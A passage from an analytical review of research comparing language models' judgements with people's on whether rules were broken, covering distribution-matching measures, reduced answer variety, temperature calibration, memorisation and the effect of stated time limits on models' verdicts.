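A model can match people's average ratings and weights exactly even when its individual answers differ from theirs. Suppose half of a sample counts only acts that violate both text and purpose as rule violations, and the other half counts acts that violate either. Their average ratings of the four visitors are 7, 4, 4 and 1. A model that gives exactly these ratings every time matches the averages, the weights and the interaction, but it rates the new shoes 4, which nobody in the sample did.

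To detect this, a researcher can compare how often people and the model give each possible answer. One measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* is the share of people who give each answer, *Q* is the model's share, and *M* is the average of the two, then

JS = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*),

with the sums running over the possible answers. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common, as with the new shoes. If people split evenly between two answers and the model always gives one of them, it is about 0.31. The measure ignores how far apart the answers are, so a model that always says 6 when people always say 7 does as badly as one that always says 1.

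Ross and colleagues used this measure on questions such as whether a fake watch is still a watch, which people answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). They first applied a lenient test, which a model passed if its single answer fell within one standard deviation of the human average. The best models passed for up to 95% of the adjective-noun combinations. A crude rule of giving 5 for adjectives like "useful" and 3 for adjectives like "fake" did nearly as well, and only Llama 3 70B beat it. The rule did well because people disagree so much about fake things that an answer in the middle of the scale almost always falls within one standard deviation of the average.

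They then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the five answers with the shares of people who chose them. Even for Llama 3 70B, the best of the models, the divergence was below their cut-off of 0.25 for only about 75% of the combinations. When asked whether a homemade cat is a cat, people spread their answers evenly from 1 to 4, presumably because some of them imagined a toy, whereas the model gave nearly all of its probability to it being a cat. The model's average divergence was 0.17, but it was 0.08 for adjectives like "useful", where nearly everyone says "definitely yes", and 0.26 for adjectives like "fake". Giving all five answers the same probability would have produced a lower divergence for the latter group, 0.20.

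Ross and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious a model's probabilities should match the shares of people who give each answer. People may disagree about whether a fake crowd is a crowd because they picture different things. The researchers therefore had Llama 3 70B write 12 short stories about each combination and answer the question separately for each story. The model's answer was yes for a story in which a company hires people to queue outside a shop, and "probably not" for one in which the crowd consists of mannequins. The stories helped with the homemade cat, which became a knitted or cardboard cat, and the divergence fell from 1.00 to 0.33. Overall, though, the stories made the match worse, with only 61% of the combinations below the cut-off.

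### Why models' answers vary less

Park and colleagues used the term "diminished diversity of thought" for a model's tendency to give less varied answers than people do. They ran 14 psychology studies on GPT-3.5 about a thousand times each, at the default temperature of 1. In six of the studies, the answers to a central question hardly varied, so the planned statistics were useless. One of the six was Knobe's study of the chairman who harms or helps the environment.

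In the studies they could analyse, the narrow spread sometimes produced very large effect sizes. Psychologists often report Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If a model shows the same difference as people but half the spread, its *d* is twice as large. In a study of whether a cheap gift can seem more generous than an expensive one, people had a *d* of 0.78 and GPT-3.5 had one of 9.25. Much of that gap may come from the model's smaller spread rather than from greater susceptibility to the effect, so it is better to compare the weights in points on the scale.

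Models since GPT-3.5 have also given less varied answers than people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave questionnaires about work to 37 models, and the median model's standard deviation was 0.55 times the human figure on one questionnaire and 0.47 times on another. Averaging the models' answers together reduced the variation further. Raising the temperature increases the variation, but even when Nunes and colleagues tuned it separately for each model, the answers varied less than people's.

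Comparing the spread of a model's answers with the spread in a human sample is a little unfair to the model. Answers in a human sample vary because people differ from one another and because each person is inconsistent. Repeated runs of one model vary only for the second reason, so they are more like one person answering the same question repeatedly, who would also mostly give the same answer. The narrow spread is a serious defect for a psychologist who wants to simulate a population, but it is mostly an advantage for Ana, who would not want the verdict on a visitor to vary from run to run.

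### How much people agree

Sampling noise limits how closely a model can be expected to match people's averages, because another sample of people would give slightly different cell means. Researchers can estimate this ceiling by randomly splitting the participants into two halves and correlating the halves' cell means. If that correlation is *r*, the reliability of the full sample's means is about 2*r*/(1 + *r*). The ceiling is the square root of that reliability, which is the correlation expected from a model that knew the true averages. A model that correlates at 0.92 with the human means has therefore almost reached the ceiling if *r* = 0.80, where the ceiling is about 0.94, but still has a real gap to close if *r* = 0.98, where it is over 0.99.

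Agreement between individuals is a much lower bar. If people's ratings of a case have a standard deviation of *s*, two people picked at random typically differ by *s*√2, but a model that always gives the average rating typically differs from a person by only *s*. In the first experiment by Nunes and colleagues, the average standard deviation was 1.16 points, so two people would typically differ by about 1.6 points, and such a model would differ from either of them by about 1.2. The model would be closer to people than they are to each other even though it doesn't answer as any of them does, so calling this "human-level agreement" would overstate the match.

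People may also disagree because they have different concepts. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Half judged animals and half judged American politicians. Each participant answered 36 questions about one animal or politician, all of them twice. Their two answers matched in 88% of cases, so they were not guessing. A statistical procedure then sorted the participants into groups with similar answers. It was biased toward fewer groups and allowed for individuals' inconsistency, but it still found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician.

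Marti and colleagues also report that two people agree only 50% of the time on average, and as little as 33% for some words. But when a question has two possible answers and a fraction *q* of people choose one of them, two random people agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is never below one half. The reported figures must therefore measure something stricter than agreement on single questions. The groups are better evidence because they don't depend on these figures.

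It is less clear that the groups correspond to different concepts. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still agree about which animals are finches. If a concept includes a word's relations to other words, they have slightly different concepts of a finch. On the sorting account, and certainly on Fodor's, they may well have the same one. The experiment does show that people overestimate how many others share their judgements. For most questions, participants guessed that about two thirds of others would agree with them, even when almost nobody did.

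This complicates comparing a model with a single human answer. If people in a population hold different concepts, their average answer may not represent any of them, just as nobody in the example above gave the new shoes a 4. A model that consistently answered like one group would then be more human-like than a model that matched the average, but it would score worse when compared with that average. A researcher who suspects such groups should look for them first and compare the model with each.

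### Three statistical mistakes

Treating 240 runs of one model like 240 people is a mistake, because an extra run often adds little information even about that model. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, models gave the same answer in all 33 runs for 82.7% of model-question pairs. If answers from the same model have a correlation of ρ, *n* runs provide as much information about models in general as one run each of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) separate models. With ρ = 0.5, 240 runs provide about as much information as one run each of two models.

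The same goes for vignettes. In the first experiment by Nunes and colleagues, most models produced 3,840 ratings each, but all the ratings concerned the same four rules, and a model that applied the concept of a vehicle oddly would do so in every run. Some of their statistical models allow for differences between rules, but four rules are too few to show how much rules differ. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* handles this better. It calculates margins of error by repeatedly resampling 34 families of related cases, keeping all the prompts and repeated answers within a family together. The margins then reflect how much the result might change with different cases, which more runs of the same cases can't show.

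Large samples also make tiny effects statistically significant. A result is significant at the usual level if data at least as extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. With 30,000 ratings and a standard deviation of 0.6, a researcher who treated the ratings as independent would find a difference of 0.014 points between two equal halves significant. That difference is negligible on a scale from 1 to 7. Differences too small to matter in practice can be significant in much smaller samples too. Among the 115 people in that first experiment, text had a weight of 3.08 in the old vignettes and 2.78 in the new ones. The difference was significant (*p* = 0.036), but by one measure it accounted for only 0.07% of the variation in ratings, and Nunes and colleagues call it small.

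Conversely, a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be large. Llama 3.2's ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.70, about 40% below people's 1.16, but the difference was not significant. The test may have had too little data to detect it. Claude 3 Opus's standard deviation, 0.59, was significantly lower than people's. These results don't show that Llama's answers vary as much as people's, or that the two models differ from each other in how much their answers vary.

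To show that two things are the same for practical purposes, a researcher has to decide in advance how large a difference she would tolerate. Suppose she would tolerate up to 0.3 points in the weight of purpose. She can then claim that a model matches people only if the whole confidence interval for the difference (the range of values that the data leave plausible) lies between −0.3 and 0.3. In the invented example, the difference is 1.25 points. That difference could fail to be statistically significant in a small enough study, but the interval would be far too wide to show that the model and people give purpose the same weight.

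## Rule application in familiar and new cases

Early comparisons of models with people reused vignettes that psychologists had already published. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, 2023) repeated eight published experiments on GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b. All four models are long out of date, and the results matter now mainly because they left open whether the models had applied the concepts or reproduced answers from their training data.

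### Eight human experiments repeated on models

One of the eight studies used Knobe's story about the chairman who harms or helps the environment. The others concerned deception, moral values, rule-breaking, consent, causation and, in two versions, how harshly people judge a risky act once they know how it turned out. Almeida and colleagues usually collected 100 sets of answers from each model and correlated the model's average answers with people's. They did not do this for the chairman study because two stories are too few for a meaningful correlation.

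| Question | GPT-4 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Is this deception forbidden, permissible or obligatory? | 0.96 | 0.82 (Gemini Pro only) |
| How bad was a risky act? (each participant sees both outcomes) | 0.96 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| Did someone break the rule? | 0.92 | 0.59 to 0.65 |
| How bad was a risky act? (each participant sees one outcome) | 0.84 | 0.44 to 0.75 |
| Which considerations are morally relevant? | 0.82 | 0.57 to 0.85 |
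| Did this person cause the outcome? | 0.68 | −0.01 to 0.40 |
| Was the consent valid? | 0.58 | 0.13 to 0.39 |

GPT-4's judgments were usually the closest to people's, but even how well they correlated varied a great deal between concepts. A model that judges rule-breaking much as people do may still judge causation or consent quite differently.

The rule-breaking experiment came from Flanagan and colleagues, who varied whether someone violated a rule's text, whether he violated its purpose, and whether that purpose was morally good or bad. Their participants were 127 students in an introductory law course at an Irish university. Violating a good purpose raised the students' ratings of rule-breaking by 2.02 points, while violating a bad one raised them by 0.35, a change that was not statistically significant. Violating a good purpose also raised all four models' ratings more than violating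 a bad one did.

GPT-4's verdicts correlated highly with people's but did not depend on the same things. The students had also rated whether the character did a bad thing, and after adjusting for those ratings, whether the rule's purpose was good or bad no longer affected their verdicts. This suggests that disapproval of the character's conduct produced the effect. For GPT-4, the moral quality of the purpose still affected the verdict after the same adjustment. Only Gemini Pro showed the same pattern as people, though its correlation with them was just 0.62. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) found a similar mismatch when people and five models judged someone who made a disclosure. The models broadly reproduced some of people's judgements, but in four of the five, judgements of the person's character depended less on how competitive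 the motive seemed than people's did.

The models also tended to exaggerate the patterns in people's judgements. About a fifth of people go against the majority on whether the chairman harmed or helped the environment intentionally, but GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 gave the majority answer in every run. When each participant saw only one outcome of the risky act, the judgements of people who saw a bad outcome and those who saw a neutral one differed by at most 0.83 standard deviations. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, the differences ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. Much of this exaggeration arose because the models' answers varied less than people's. The gap in variation was smaller for rule-breaking, where the average standard deviation was 1.36 for models and 1.58 for people.

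Consent is the clearest case where models differed from people in the direction of an effect and not just its size. People rated a capable adult's consent as at least as valid when the adult hadn't thought the decision through as when they had (6.38 against 5.98). The three models with enough usable answers rated consent as less valid when the adult hadn't thought it through. Almeida and colleagues point out that the accepted view among academics is that consent is valid only if it is autonomous, so the models may have been closer to the experts than the human participants were.

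### The memorisation objection

Almeida and colleagues accepted that memorisation might explain some of the matches, especially for Knobe's story and the questionnaire on moral values, which are old and much cited. But they noted that the models also matched people on the deception experiment, which was still a manuscript, and mostly matched them on the experiments about risky acts, which had only just appeared. They concluded that having the vignettes in the training data may be enough for a close match but isn't necessary.

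The argument that a model can match people's answers without having seen the experiment in training is weaker than it looks, because a manuscript can be on the web long before a journal publishes it. Researchers could answer this objection only by writing new vignettes. The study's own correlations suggest that seeing an experiment in training isn't enough either. The causation experiment had been in print since 2017, yet Claude 2.1's answers had no correlation with people's.

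### The same rules with new cases

Nunes and colleagues did this in Study 1A, the first of their five experiments. They took the four published rules, about dogs, vehicles, shoes and shooting, and wrote a new version of each along with four new cases. These are the two versions of the rule about dogs in a restaurant.

| | Published version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | "No Dogs Permitted" | "Dogs are forbidden" |
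| Purpose | to prevent interruptions by unruly pets | to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers |
| Violates both | Joe brings his unruly pet dog. | Vicky brings her noisy pet dog. |
| Violates text only | Derek, who is blind, brings his well-trained guide dog. | Louis, who has a disability, brings a well-behaved service dog. |
| Violates purpose only | Bill brings his naughty pet monkey. | Paula brings her squawking pet parrot. |
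| Violates neither | Steve has a dinner meeting with colleagues. | Josh takes his friend Lara to lunch. |

The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and kept 115 after exclusions. They also ran GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B 240 times each. Each person and run judged either the 16 published cases or the 16 new ones. Before collecting data, they publicly recorded their prediction that text and purpose would count equally in both sets.

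Text and purpose both affected the ratings of people and of every model, including on the new cases. But the prediction that the weights would be equal on the published and new cases was wrong. Among people, the weight of the text fell from 3.08 points on the published cases to 2.78 on the new ones, a drop of about a tenth, which is too small to notice in a single verdict.

The models' answers shifted in the same direction as people's, but further. The weight they gave the text ranged from about 3.4 to 4.2 across the four models on the published cases and from about 2.6 to 3.6 on the new ones. Both ends of the range fell by roughly 0.7, more than twice the human drop. The models also gave purpose more weight on the new cases, with the range rising from about 1.7–2.6 to 2.4–3.2. Nunes and colleagues report no corresponding rise among people, so people may not have made this second shift.

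### Matching the spread of human answers

Earlier researchers had set the temperature to zero, left it at the default or picked a value after a few trials. None of these choices shows whether a model's answers vary too little because of the model or because of the setting. Nunes and colleagues therefore chose each model's temperature by a fixed procedure:

1. They calculated the standard deviation of people's ratings in each cell of the design.
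2. They ran the design ten times on each model at each of a series of temperatures, going up in steps of 0.1, or 0.2 for GPT-4o, whose scale runs to 2 and not 1.
3. At each temperature, they calculated the model's standard deviation in every cell, subtracted the human one, squared the differences and averaged them.
4. They kept the temperature with the smallest average.

In symbols, they minimised

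*E*(*T*) = (1/*n*) Σ (*s*ₖ(*T*) − *h*ₖ)²,

where *n* is the number of cells, *h*ₖ is the human standard deviation in cell *k*, and *s*ₖ(*T*) is the model's at temperature *T*. The procedure picked 1.0 for Llama, 0.9 for Gemini, 0.4 for Claude and 1.8 for GPT-4o.

Raising the temperature only partly worked. In the main experiment, the models' answers still varied less than people's, and models gave the same answer to some vignettes in every run. One reason is that temperature only flattens the probabilities a model already assigns. If a model gives 99.9% to "7" and the rest to "6", it will still answer "7" about 97% of the time at a temperature of 2, and the standard deviation will be only 0.17. People's answers vary more than that, partly because some people care more about a rule's wording than others do, and temperature does not create that kind of difference between runs.

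Claude's best temperature setting was 0.4, which is odd. If its answers had varied less than people's in every cell at every temperature, the best setting should have been near the top of the scale, because a higher temperature normally widens the spread. Higher temperatures may have made the answers vary too much in some cells while others were still too uniform. Temperature affects every cell at once, so it can't be used to widen the spread in one and narrow it in another. Alternatively, ten runs may have been too few to estimate the standard deviations reliably.

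Calibration also slightly changes the average ratings, and therefore the weights. In the earlier example of a model that gives 0.7 to "7", 0.2 to "6" and 0.1 to "5", the average rating is 6.6 at a temperature of 1 but about 6.3 at 2, because lower ratings become more common and there is no rating above 7 to balance them. Each weight therefore holds only for the temperature at which it was calculated. Setting the rule for choosing the temperature in advance at least stops researchers from picking the one that gives the result they want.

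### Newer models, reworded instructions and reversed scales

Study 1B repeated the experiment on Qwen 3, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Nunes and colleagues chose smaller, cheaper models because courts and agencies are more likely to use these at scale. They combined four system prompts with two directions of the rating scale and ran each model about 240 times under each of the eight combinations. They calibrated temperature for Qwen (0.9) and Claude (0.8). For GPT-5 Mini and Gemini, where changing the temperature was discouraged or impossible, they varied the reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The lowest settings they used, "none" for Gemini and "minimal" for GPT-5 Mini, came closest to matching the spread in human responses.

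The comparison used the same 115 participants as before. Each model had 16 correlations with people, one for each combination of prompt, scale and set of vignettes. Across the four models, the lowest of these 64 correlations was 0.775, for GPT-5 Mini, and the median was 0.9085. All four models correlated better with people on the new vignettes than on the published ones. If the models were mostly recalling stored answers, we would expect the opposite, since the published vignettes had been available for longer. But the new ones were also online by then, so some of these models could have been trained on them.

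The sizes of the effects varied with the vignettes, the prompt and the scale. The estimated effect of text ranged from 1.75 to 2.72 and that of purpose from 0.8 to 1.19. All of these effects were in the expected direction, and both text and purpose remained significant for every model in every subset of the data. But a perfectly robust judge would give the text the same weight with or without an instruction to reply with only a number, because that instruction has nothing to do with whether Vicky broke the rule.

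Some models also had many missing ratings. Gemini 3 Flash produced only 18,714 usable ratings out of a possible 30,560, mostly because the researchers stopped any run in which the model did not give the expected answer to an attention check. Its results describe only the runs that passed this check.

The models' answers still varied less than people's. The difference in spread was significant for all four models when the researchers analyzed each combination of prompt and scale separately, but only for Gemini (0.55) and Qwen (0.59) when they pooled the combinations. Pooling makes a model look more varied because it counts changes in its answers between prompts as part of the spread. Those changes come from the experimenter's wording, so they aren't evidence of diversity of opinion.

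Newer and larger models released by July 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, also responded to both text and purpose in a later experiment by the same team. That experiment does little to address the memorisation objection, because it reused vignettes from Flanagan and colleagues.

### What the unpredicted shift rules out

A program can't simply look up a rating for the new vignette about Paula and her parrot, but it could match the parrot to Bill's monkey, which plays the same part, and repeat the monkey's rating. Its answers on the new vignettes would look sensible and would depend on both the rule's text and its purpose. Good answers on these vignettes therefore don't rule out such a program.

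All eight models gave text less weight in the new set than in the published one. A program that gave each new case the rating of its published counterpart would have given text exactly the same weight in both sets, so the models must have been responding to something in the new cases themselves. The first four models could not have learned from published text about a difference that Nunes and colleagues had not expected and discovered only afterwards.

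They say that the difference is hard to articulate, but the restaurant cases suggest one possible explanation. The new rule is explicitly about noise, and a squawking parrot is noisy. The published rule is meant to prevent interruptions, and a naughty monkey might or might not interrupt anyone. If the parrot violates its rule's purpose more clearly, it should get a higher rating than the monkey. Raising the rating of the case that violates only the rule's purpose by *δ*, and leaving the others alone, lowers the weight of the text by *δ*/2 and raises the weight of purpose by *δ*/2, since that case is one of two in each average. This fits the models' results, in which the two weights moved in opposite directions by similar amounts. A lower rating for the service dog than for the guide dog would have the same effect, so the weights alone can't show which case was responsible. Replacing the monkey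 with a parrot and changing nothing else would test this.

This explanation fits people less well. If the human shift had the same cause, people's weight for purpose should have risen by about 0.30, and the experiment could detect that rise about as well as the fall in their weight for text. So people and models may have been responding to different things.

The human shift may also be a fluke. The analysis tested four effects involving the difference between old and new vignettes, and four independent tests have about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of producing at least one significant result by luck. The one significant effect had a *p*-value of 0.036, not far below the usual threshold of 0.05. The analysis also seems to have allowed people to differ in how readily they see violations but not in how much they care about the rule's text, which would make that *p*-value too small. Study 1B confirmed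 the shift in four more models but not in any more people. The eight models learned from much the same text and react similarly to the same vignettes, so their shifts are not independent. If the human shift was luck, there was about an even chance that the models' shift would go the same way.

The shared shift is considerably better evidence against memorisation than for a human-like grasp of rules, though Nunes and colleagues use it for both. The argument against the program that matches each case to its counterpart needs only the models' data, so it would hold even if people had shown no shift. The claim that models picked up the same subtle difference as people depends on a small effect in one sample of 115.

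### How far the results extend

All the new cases use the same four rules as the old ones, and two of those rules are about animals. Legal philosophers have argued for decades about what counts as a vehicle under a rule banning vehicles from the park, so a model's training data probably contains far more about that rule than most of the human participants have read. The model may have learned from these discussions that both wording and purpose matter, and then applied this to the new cases. That would be learning rather than look-up, and people presumably acquire the concept partly in the same way. But because the vignettes always state the rule's purpose, it would not show that the model can work out a purpose nobody has stated.

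Models' judgements don't always shift when a small edit to the wording changes the meaning. One moral scenario in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* describes someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. In the altered version, the person pays off debts before buying food for their children. People's average moral rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's rose slightly, from 3.7 to 3.81. GPT-4o-mini is a small model, and the questions were about morality rather than rules, but the result is a reason not to generalise from four rules to everything a model might have to judge. New vignettes that keep the old scheme are an easier test than familiar vignettes with a crucial change.

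Real rules also usually come in sets. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) asked models whether a scenario violated a particular rule, showing them either that rule alone or the full set of 57. The models found fewer violations when they saw the full set. Other rules can be relevant, since one may create an exception to another, but general leniency looks more like a failure of robustness. If Ana gave a model her whole list of house rules, it might excuse a visitor it would have judged to be breaking the shoe rule had it seen only that rule.

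The experiments on rules also come from closely connected researchers. Almeida and Nunes worked on both comparisons with models, and Almeida and Flanagan had worked on the human experiments that supplied the vignettes. The studies are therefore similar partly because they share methods, though this is no reason to distrust their results. Work on other legal concepts gives some outside support. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) covers negligence, consent and contracts, and reports that certain models generally got the direction of human effects right but often overstated or understated their size. In its negligence study, for example, models responded even more strongly than people to whether conduct was socially normal.

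*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 difficult questions about what is reasonable in law. The models' answers tended to agree with people's, but they varied less and leaned towards governments and corporations. On 19 questions, the models' answers were significantly higher or lower than people's, though usually by a modest amount. One exception was a question about detaining immigrants, where a randomly chosen model answer was higher than a randomly chosen human answer about 94% of the time.

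## Whether a model should copy the effect of time pressure

People who have to decide within four seconds whether someone broke a rule rely less on the rule's text and more on its purpose than people who have to wait fifteen seconds. A researcher can tell a language model that it has only four seconds, but this doesn't reduce the time the model has. Nunes and colleagues use this difference to distinguish competence from human-likeness, arguing that a competent model should ignore the stated time limit even though this makes its answers less like those of hurried people.

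### The argument

Written out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Someone who is competent with a concept is robust to irrelevant details.
2. A sentence about a time limit doesn't change how much computation a model puts into an answer that is a single token long.
3. So for such a model the sentence is an irrelevant detail, and a competent model gives the same verdict whatever the sentence says.
4. People give different verdicts under real time limits.
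5. So a model can apply the concept competently without responding as people do.

The second step is a claim about how models work. A typical model performs the same operations for each token it produces, so a rating of 6 takes as much computation after "hurry" as after "take your time". A hurried person has less opportunity to reconsider her first reaction, but a model that answers in one token has the same opportunity either way. Nunes and colleagues describe the route from time pressure to verdict as "blocked". If an instruction to hurry still changes the model's answer, its wording must have caused the change.

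The third step does not follow from the first two, because a sentence can be irrelevant to how much computation the model does or to whether Tom broke Ana's rule. Robustness concerns only whether he broke the rule. The sentence "Tom's shoes are covered in mud" doesn't add any computation either, but it is obviously relevant to that question.

The argument therefore also needs the premise that the time someone has to judge Tom doesn't affect whether he broke the rule. If this is true, it is true for people as well, and some of the hurried participants made mistakes. The claim about computation then adds only that lack of time can't excuse a model's mistakes as it can a hurried person's.

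### Telling four models to hurry

In Study 2A, Nunes and colleagues adapted the human experiment for GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. They stated at the start of the prompt that participants would either have a short time to answer or get time to think. After each vignette, they added the reminder "Remember: you will only have 4 seconds to answer" or "Remember: you must reflect 15 seconds before answering". They left out the written justification, which might have worked as a chain of thought, and the practice round. Every valid answer was a single token. They had registered no prediction, so they treat the results as exploratory.

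The rule's text and purpose both affected GPT-4o's and Llama's verdicts, but the reminder had no detectable effect. GPT-4o failed the attention check so often that the researchers had to add 120 runs to the original 240, and only 228 of the 360 were usable.

The reminder did affect the other two models. The table gives the percentage of "rule broken" answers in cases where the rule's text and purpose conflict. The figures for people come from Flanagan and colleagues.

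| | New shoes (text-only), hurried | New shoes (text-only), delayed | Dirty feet (purpose-only), hurried | Dirty feet (purpose-only), delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52 | 67 | 43 | 26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54 | 70 | 46 | 49 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 89 | 98 | 18 | 24 |

The shoes and feet in the headings stand for the corresponding cases under all eight rules in the experiment. In the text-only cases, both models' answers changed as people's did, and Gemini's percentages are almost the same as people's. In the purpose-only cases, people who waited were much less likely to see a violation, while Gemini's answers hardly changed and Claude became slightly more likely to see one.

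Subtracting the purpose-only figure from the text-only figure shows how strongly people and each model favour text over purpose. Under time pressure, this gap grew from 9 points to 41 for people, from 8 to 21 for Gemini, and only from 71 to 74 for Claude. Claude hardly became more textualist. It mostly became more likely to find a violation whenever text and purpose disagreed, so its response to time pressure doesn't seem very human-like.

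Memorisation doesn't easily explain Gemini's close match to the human results in the text-only cases. Those results came out in 2023, before its training cut-off, but a model that had memorised them should have got the purpose-only cases right as well.

The design also makes it hard to tell which words changed the models' answers. Every prompt contained one of the two reminders, so a difference between them could mean that "4 seconds" made the models less textualist or that "15 seconds" made them more so. The 15-second reminder also includes an instruction to "reflect", so a model that then reads a rule more strictly may be sensibly following an instruction to take care. Adding a group with no reminder and another told to "wait" but not to "reflect" would help separate these explanations.

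### Four newer models

Study 2B repeated the test on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3, with four system prompts and two directions of the response scale. This time the reminder affected every model. When told to wait, Claude Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash shifted towards the text, as people did, while GPT-5 Mini and Qwen gave purpose more weight.

To test whether these effects were robust, Nunes and colleagues repeated the analysis on six subsets of each model's data, one for each system prompt and one for each direction of the scale. Text and purpose mattered in all six, but the reminder's effects were less consistent. For Claude Haiku, the changes in the weight of text and the weight of purpose were each significant in four subsets. For Qwen, the reminder had a significant effect in only two.

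Some of this inconsistency is expected. Each system prompt's subset contains only a quarter of the data, so a small but real effect will often fail to reach significance there, though the much larger effects of text and purpose usually will reach it. Even so, the experiment gives no good reason to expect a particular shift from a model under an untested prompt.

Across these subsets, the models' average verdicts correlated with people's at between 0.56 and 0.937, with a median of 0.776. These correlations are almost no evidence about the effect of time pressure, because most of the variation is between clear violations and clear compliance, and a model can match that without responding to the reminder. Suppose a model gave the same answer under both reminders, always halfway between the hurried and the delayed human figures. It would show no effect of time, yet its correlation with people,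 calculated from the percentages that Flanagan and colleagues report, would be about 0.985.

Nunes and colleagues note that the human pattern was most apparent in the models with fewer parameters, and suggest that these smaller models may be more prone to memorisation. There are several reasons to doubt this. They chose the newer models for being small and cheap, but the developers of most of the eight models have not published their sizes. Of the two models whose sizes are public, the one in the supposedly smaller group is larger. Qwen 3 has 235 billion parameters, though it uses only about 22 billion of them for any one token, while Llama 3.2, in the supposedly larger group, has 90 billion. Neither Qwen 3 nor GPT-5 Mini showed the human pattern, so only half of the supposedly smaller models did.

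The newer models were also trained differently, and Study 2B had about eight times as many runs of each model. Its margins of error are therefore nearly three times narrower, so an effect that Study 2A would have missed in GPT-4o could easily have been significant in Study 2B. Later training cut-offs don't neatly explain the pattern either, because Gemini 3 Flash answered as people do and Qwen didn't, even though Qwen's training data reportedly runs later, to June 2025. Comparing models of different sizes within one family, as Nunes and colleagues recommend, would remove most of these problems.

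They also disclose that the models judged four cases when told to hurry and eight when told to wait, the reverse of the human experiment. If earlier cases and answers stay in the model's input, its later verdicts may depend on them. For example, it may judge a visitor differently after calling a similar one a rule-breaker. A difference between the reminders could then be partly due to the number of cases in each series. Comparing only the first case in each run would settle this without new data.

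### What the sentence can change

The premise about computation is true if it concerns the amount of computation. But the sentence must affect what the model computes, because otherwise no model's answers could have shifted. So "blocked" applies only to the route from less time to less thinking, and the sentence can still affect answers through its meaning.

Even the claim about the amount of computation holds only for one-token answers, because a model that can write before it answers can use less computation by writing less. In Study 2B, the researchers had to extract ratings from some free-format answers, and GPT-5 Mini ran at "minimal" reasoning effort, which is not the same as none.

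Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, found that models write less when a user says they are in a hurry. They gave six open-weight models 2,017 questions and asked for step-by-step reasoning. In the urgent version, the prompt also said something like "I'm in a big hurry right now." Answers were on average 10.6% shorter on common-sense questions, 8.4% shorter on school mathematics and 5.5% shorter on difficult science questions. Qwen 2.5 72B's answers shortened the most, from 206 tokens to 164 on the common-sense questions.

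Accuracy hardly changed on the two easier sets, and Wang and colleagues report that it rose for five of the six models on the science questions. There were few science questions, so the rise may not mean much. But the results suggest a reasonable standard for a model that can reason at length. A user's hurry should affect how long the answer is, but not whether it is yes or no. If Ana were rushing to catch a train, the model would meet this standard by giving her a shorter explanation and the same verdict on Tom.

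Wang and colleagues also made a game, BombRush, in which the time limit is real. A model has to move across a grid and find a bomb before it explodes, and the tokens it writes run down the countdown. In one setting, every 500 tokens use up five seconds. Llama 3.3 70B and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, wrote less at each step as time ran out. Qwen 2.5 72B barely changed, but it had been writing very little to begin with. A version of the rule experiment with this kind of countdown could actually cut a model's deliberation short, which would match what hurried participants faced much more closely than a sentence in the prompt about four seconds.

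### If the setting is part of the concept

In a March 2025 version of their paper, since revised, Nunes and colleagues did not say which models had done better in Study 2A. GPT-4o and Llama were more competent if haste distorts human judgement, but Gemini and Claude were if people are right to take the setting into account. They concluded that either answer would support crediting the models with considerable conceptual capacity.

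The experiment gives this conclusion little support, because almost any result would have counted in the models' favor. A model that shifted was considered sensitive to context, and one that didn't was considered robust. The August 2026 version is better because Nunes and colleagues set sensitivity and robustness as the standard of competence and predict that competent models will ignore the mentions of time. In Study 2B, all four models failed to meet this prediction to some degree. Nunes and colleagues describe the overall results as mixed and take them to illustrate the difference between competence and human-likeness.

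But the newer version doesn't show that time is irrelevant to the concept for people. Nunes and colleagues still allow that people may shift because they are using limited time sensibly. If so, part of the case against the models that shifted no longer holds.

Whether a model has reason to shift its judgment under time pressure depends on whose setting counts, its own or that of the person it advises. Suppose that the park keeper who has seconds to decide about a van is right to go by the likely harm. A model that reads "you will only have 4 seconds to answer" is in the same circumstances under both reminders, so it has no reason to shift if it is judging for itself. It does have a reason if it is advising the keeper. So making the setting part of the concept doesn't automatically make the human-like models the more competent ones. They would also have to shift in the right way, and Gemini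 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus did so only in the text-only cases.

The experiments also don't establish that the models which ignored the reminder were less human-like. People had a real time limit, whereas the models only read a sentence about one, and no experiment gave people that sentence without the limit. If people with no time limit read "you will only have 4 seconds" and answered as they would have without it, then GPT-4o and Llama would have responded to the sentence as people do.

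Participants under the real time limit also had to rely on memory. Flanagan and colleagues showed each vignette in three parts, for five seconds each, then showed all three parts again to the delayed participants, who could reread them while deciding. A model always has the whole vignette in its input. Some of the effect in humans may therefore come from forgetting the rule's exact wording, which would lead people to give the text less weight. This would count further in favor of the models that didn't shift, because the wording was still in their input. It would also mean that people don't respond to time pressure itself, and that a hurried person who could still see the rule might judge much like someone who had waited.

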